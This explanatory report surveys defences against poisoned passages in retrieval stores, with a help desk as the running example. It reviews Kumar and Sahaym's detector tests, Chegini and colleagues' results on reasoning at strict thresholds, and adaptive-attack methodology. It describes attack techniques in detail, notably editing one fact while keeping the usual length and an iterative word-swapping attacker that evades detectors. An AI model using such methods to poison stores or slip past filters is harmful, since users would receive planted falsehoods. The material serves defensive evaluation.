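Comparing three kinds of padding helped explain the misses of the perplexity filter, which flags improbable wording. The filter missed 36.1% of passages padded with real sentences but none of those padded with shuffled words, so the fluency of the padding, not its length, had hidden the planted claim. An earlier draft led with the 36.1% figure as evidence of a length effect, a claim Kumar and Sahaym withdrew.

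Removing both the question and the length difference lowered the detector's AUROC in the medical store to 0.503, which is no better than guessing, and changing the threshold would not help. But the retriever then returned only 18% of the planted passages. The attacker did better by taking a genuine passage, changing only the target fact and matching the usual length. Among the altered passages that were retrieved, the detector missed all of those in the medical store, 94.8% on Natural Questions and 49.7% in a store of legal contracts. The retriever still returned between 76% and 96% of the altered passages. This test is the closest of all these to the altered refund entry.

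The study has important limits. Kumar and Sahaym used one retriever and no reranker, each store held only 21,000 to 34,000 documents, and each result rests on 40 questions. In three of the four stores, they generated the planted text from templates, which probably made it easier to detect. They also rebuilt most of the filters themselves, and an error in an early version of their DRS made it flag 94.5% of clean medical passages. The corrected version flagged 3.5%.

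The padding result applies mainly to one detector. A different type of model, trained on the same features, caught all the padded passages, although it too failed once both clues were gone. The test on PoisonedRAG's own passages is stronger evidence because the attack's developers wrote that text.

### What 21 evaluations reported

Kumar and Sahaym also checked how researchers had tested 21 defences:

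| Planted text in the evaluation | Number |
|---|---|
| Contains the exact target question | 8 |
| Has a length or repetition clue instead | 5 |
| Has neither the question nor such a clue | 2 |
| Impossible to tell from what was published | 6 |

Five evaluations contained a length or repetition clue to which passages were planted. In one, the planted passages had 119 to 162 words and every clean passage had exactly 100, so counting words gave an AUROC of 0.999. Others repeated the false text up to ten times in one passage.

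Twelve of the 21 defences in the survey reported no false-positive rate at the threshold their developers would use, and only one reported a ranking measure such as AUROC. For most of these defences, a help desk couldn't work out how many good entries it would lose. Munir and colleagues, whose TRIS filter is in the survey, say their most pressing next step is to test on full-sized collections, which they need to do to measure false positives in production.

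Kumar and Sahaym propose two checks that need no detector: the share of planted passages that contain the exact question, and the share whose length falls between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the clean passages. A set is probably too easy if every planted passage contains the exact question or very few fall within that length range. The two figures predicted well which stores produced near-perfect scores, but they were misleading for individual results in 40 of 90 cases. A set that passes both checks may still contain clues that nobody has thought to measure.

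### Reasoning and strict thresholds

A help desk might hope that a model that reasons before it decides would raise fewer false alarms. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, tested this on two tasks: spotting unsafe text, and spotting answers that the supplied passages don't support. They ran the same models with and without written reasoning. Recall is the share of bad items caught, or 100% minus the miss rate. Each cell gives the result without reasoning, then with it:

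| Model and task | Accuracy | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, trained to spot unsafe text | 76.9% / 80.6% | 40.0% / 13.8% | 62.6% / 46.0% |
| Lynx 8B, unsupported answers | 71.9% / 83.0% | 46.5% / 35.4% | 59.0% / 60.5% |
| QwQ 32B, unsupported answers | 81.4% / 85.8% | 51.8% / 39.2% | 65.6% / 69.1% |

Reasoning made all three models more accurate overall but worse at the strictest setting, and overconfidence seems to be the reason. In one example, a model gave a harmless text a 9% chance of being unsafe at first and 99% by the end of its reasoning. When some clean items score as high as the worst ones, a threshold high enough to let the clean items through also lets through many bad ones.

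This doesn't happen on every dataset. On questions about Covid, reasoning raised QwQ's recall at 1% false positives from 26.6% to 70.6%, apparently because it made very few false alarms there to begin with. Averaging the scores from both modes raised recall to 79.2%, but requires running the model twice. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number worked badly. At 1% false positives, QwQ's stated confidence caught no unsafe text on several datasets.

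Chegini and colleagues didn't test planted passages, and their models date from 2025 or earlier. Their results are still a good reason to compare detectors at the false-positive rate the help desk can tolerate, since the more accurate detector may be the worse choice at that rate.

### Testing against an attacker who adapts

Testing a detector on a fixed set of planted passages overstates its protection, because a real attacker can keep rewriting a passage until it gets through. Researchers learned this earlier from work on images altered to fool classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls for an adaptive attack built after the defence is complete. If the developers then change the defence, they need a new attack to test it.

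It also recommends scoring the best attack on each item instead of averaging. Suppose three attacks each get 20 of 100 false entries past a filter. The average success rate is 20%, but if the attacks succeed on different entries, an attacker who can choose the best one for each entry gets 60 through.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) treats a test against an unaware attacker as only a sanity check. If an adaptive attack does hardly better than an ordinary one, the adaptive attack was probably badly designed. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) applies the same principle to language models and lets the attacker improve each attempt by running it against the defence.

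Kumar and Sahaym tested their own detector against an attacker that adapted to its decisions. The attacker started from an edited genuine passage and swapped words, with up to 500 tries per passage. After each try, it learned only whether the detector let the passage through. The detector's miss rate rose from 3.0% to 97.7%, and the retriever still returned 87% of the passages. The same passages raised the RAGuard chunk filter's miss rate from 16.2% to 89.7%, although the attacker had never tested them against that filter. TrustRAG's clustering step still missed only 6.9%, but it flagged 48.7% of clean passages. An attacker who targeted those two filters directly would probably do better.

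Munir and colleagues distinguish four levels of attacker knowledge: the attacker doesn't know about the filter, knows its design, also knows its second embedding model, or knows everything, including the thresholds. They tested only the first two levels, and TRIS already did much worse at the second than at the first.

Even without an adaptive attacker, a small change in the test set can alter the result. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector whose AUROC fell from 0.999 with one planted passage to 0.46 with five. *ShieldRAG* (2026) reports that its defence kept attack success at 2% or less on Natural Questions when the planted passages came from one attack. When they came from several, attack success was 5% and accuracy fell from at least 85% to 77%.

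The help desk could run its own adaptive test like this:

1. Fix the detector and its threshold.
2. Give a tester the full design and a copy to try passages on.
3. Have the tester change one value in a genuine entry and reword it until it passes or the agreed number of tries runs out.
4. Count a success only if the search still returns the entry, the false claim is intact and the detector lets it through.
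5. Repeat the test whenever someone changes the detector.

The fourth step prevents exaggeration in the other direction. In the medical store, the detector missed every retrieved passage that had lost both clues, but the search returned few such passages.

### What a detector report must contain

The items below combine Kumar and Sahaym's reporting rules with the base-rate calculation. The results are invented, for a detector that scans the help desk's 20,000 passages:

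| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Planted passages | 200 genuine entries with one value changed in each |
| Clues from construction | None contains the test question, and 94% have an ordinary length |
| Clean passages | 10,000, of which 500 are genuine corrections |
| Threshold | Chosen beforehand on 5,000 other clean passages |
| False positives | 10 of 10,000, or 0.1% (95% interval 0.05% to 0.18%) |
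| False positives among corrections | 8 of 500, or 1.6% |
| Misses on the fixed set | 60 of 200, or 30% |
| Adaptive test | 50 tries per entry, after which 126 of 200 (63%) were retrieved and got through |
| Precision on the fixed set's miss rate | 7%, 41% or 88% if the store holds 2, 20 or 200 planted passages |

The last row gives a range because nobody knows how many planted passages a real store contains. To compare two detectors, the help desk should set both to the same false-positive rate. Otherwise a filter that blocks most of the store, which Kumar and Sahaym do not count as a detector, could appear better.
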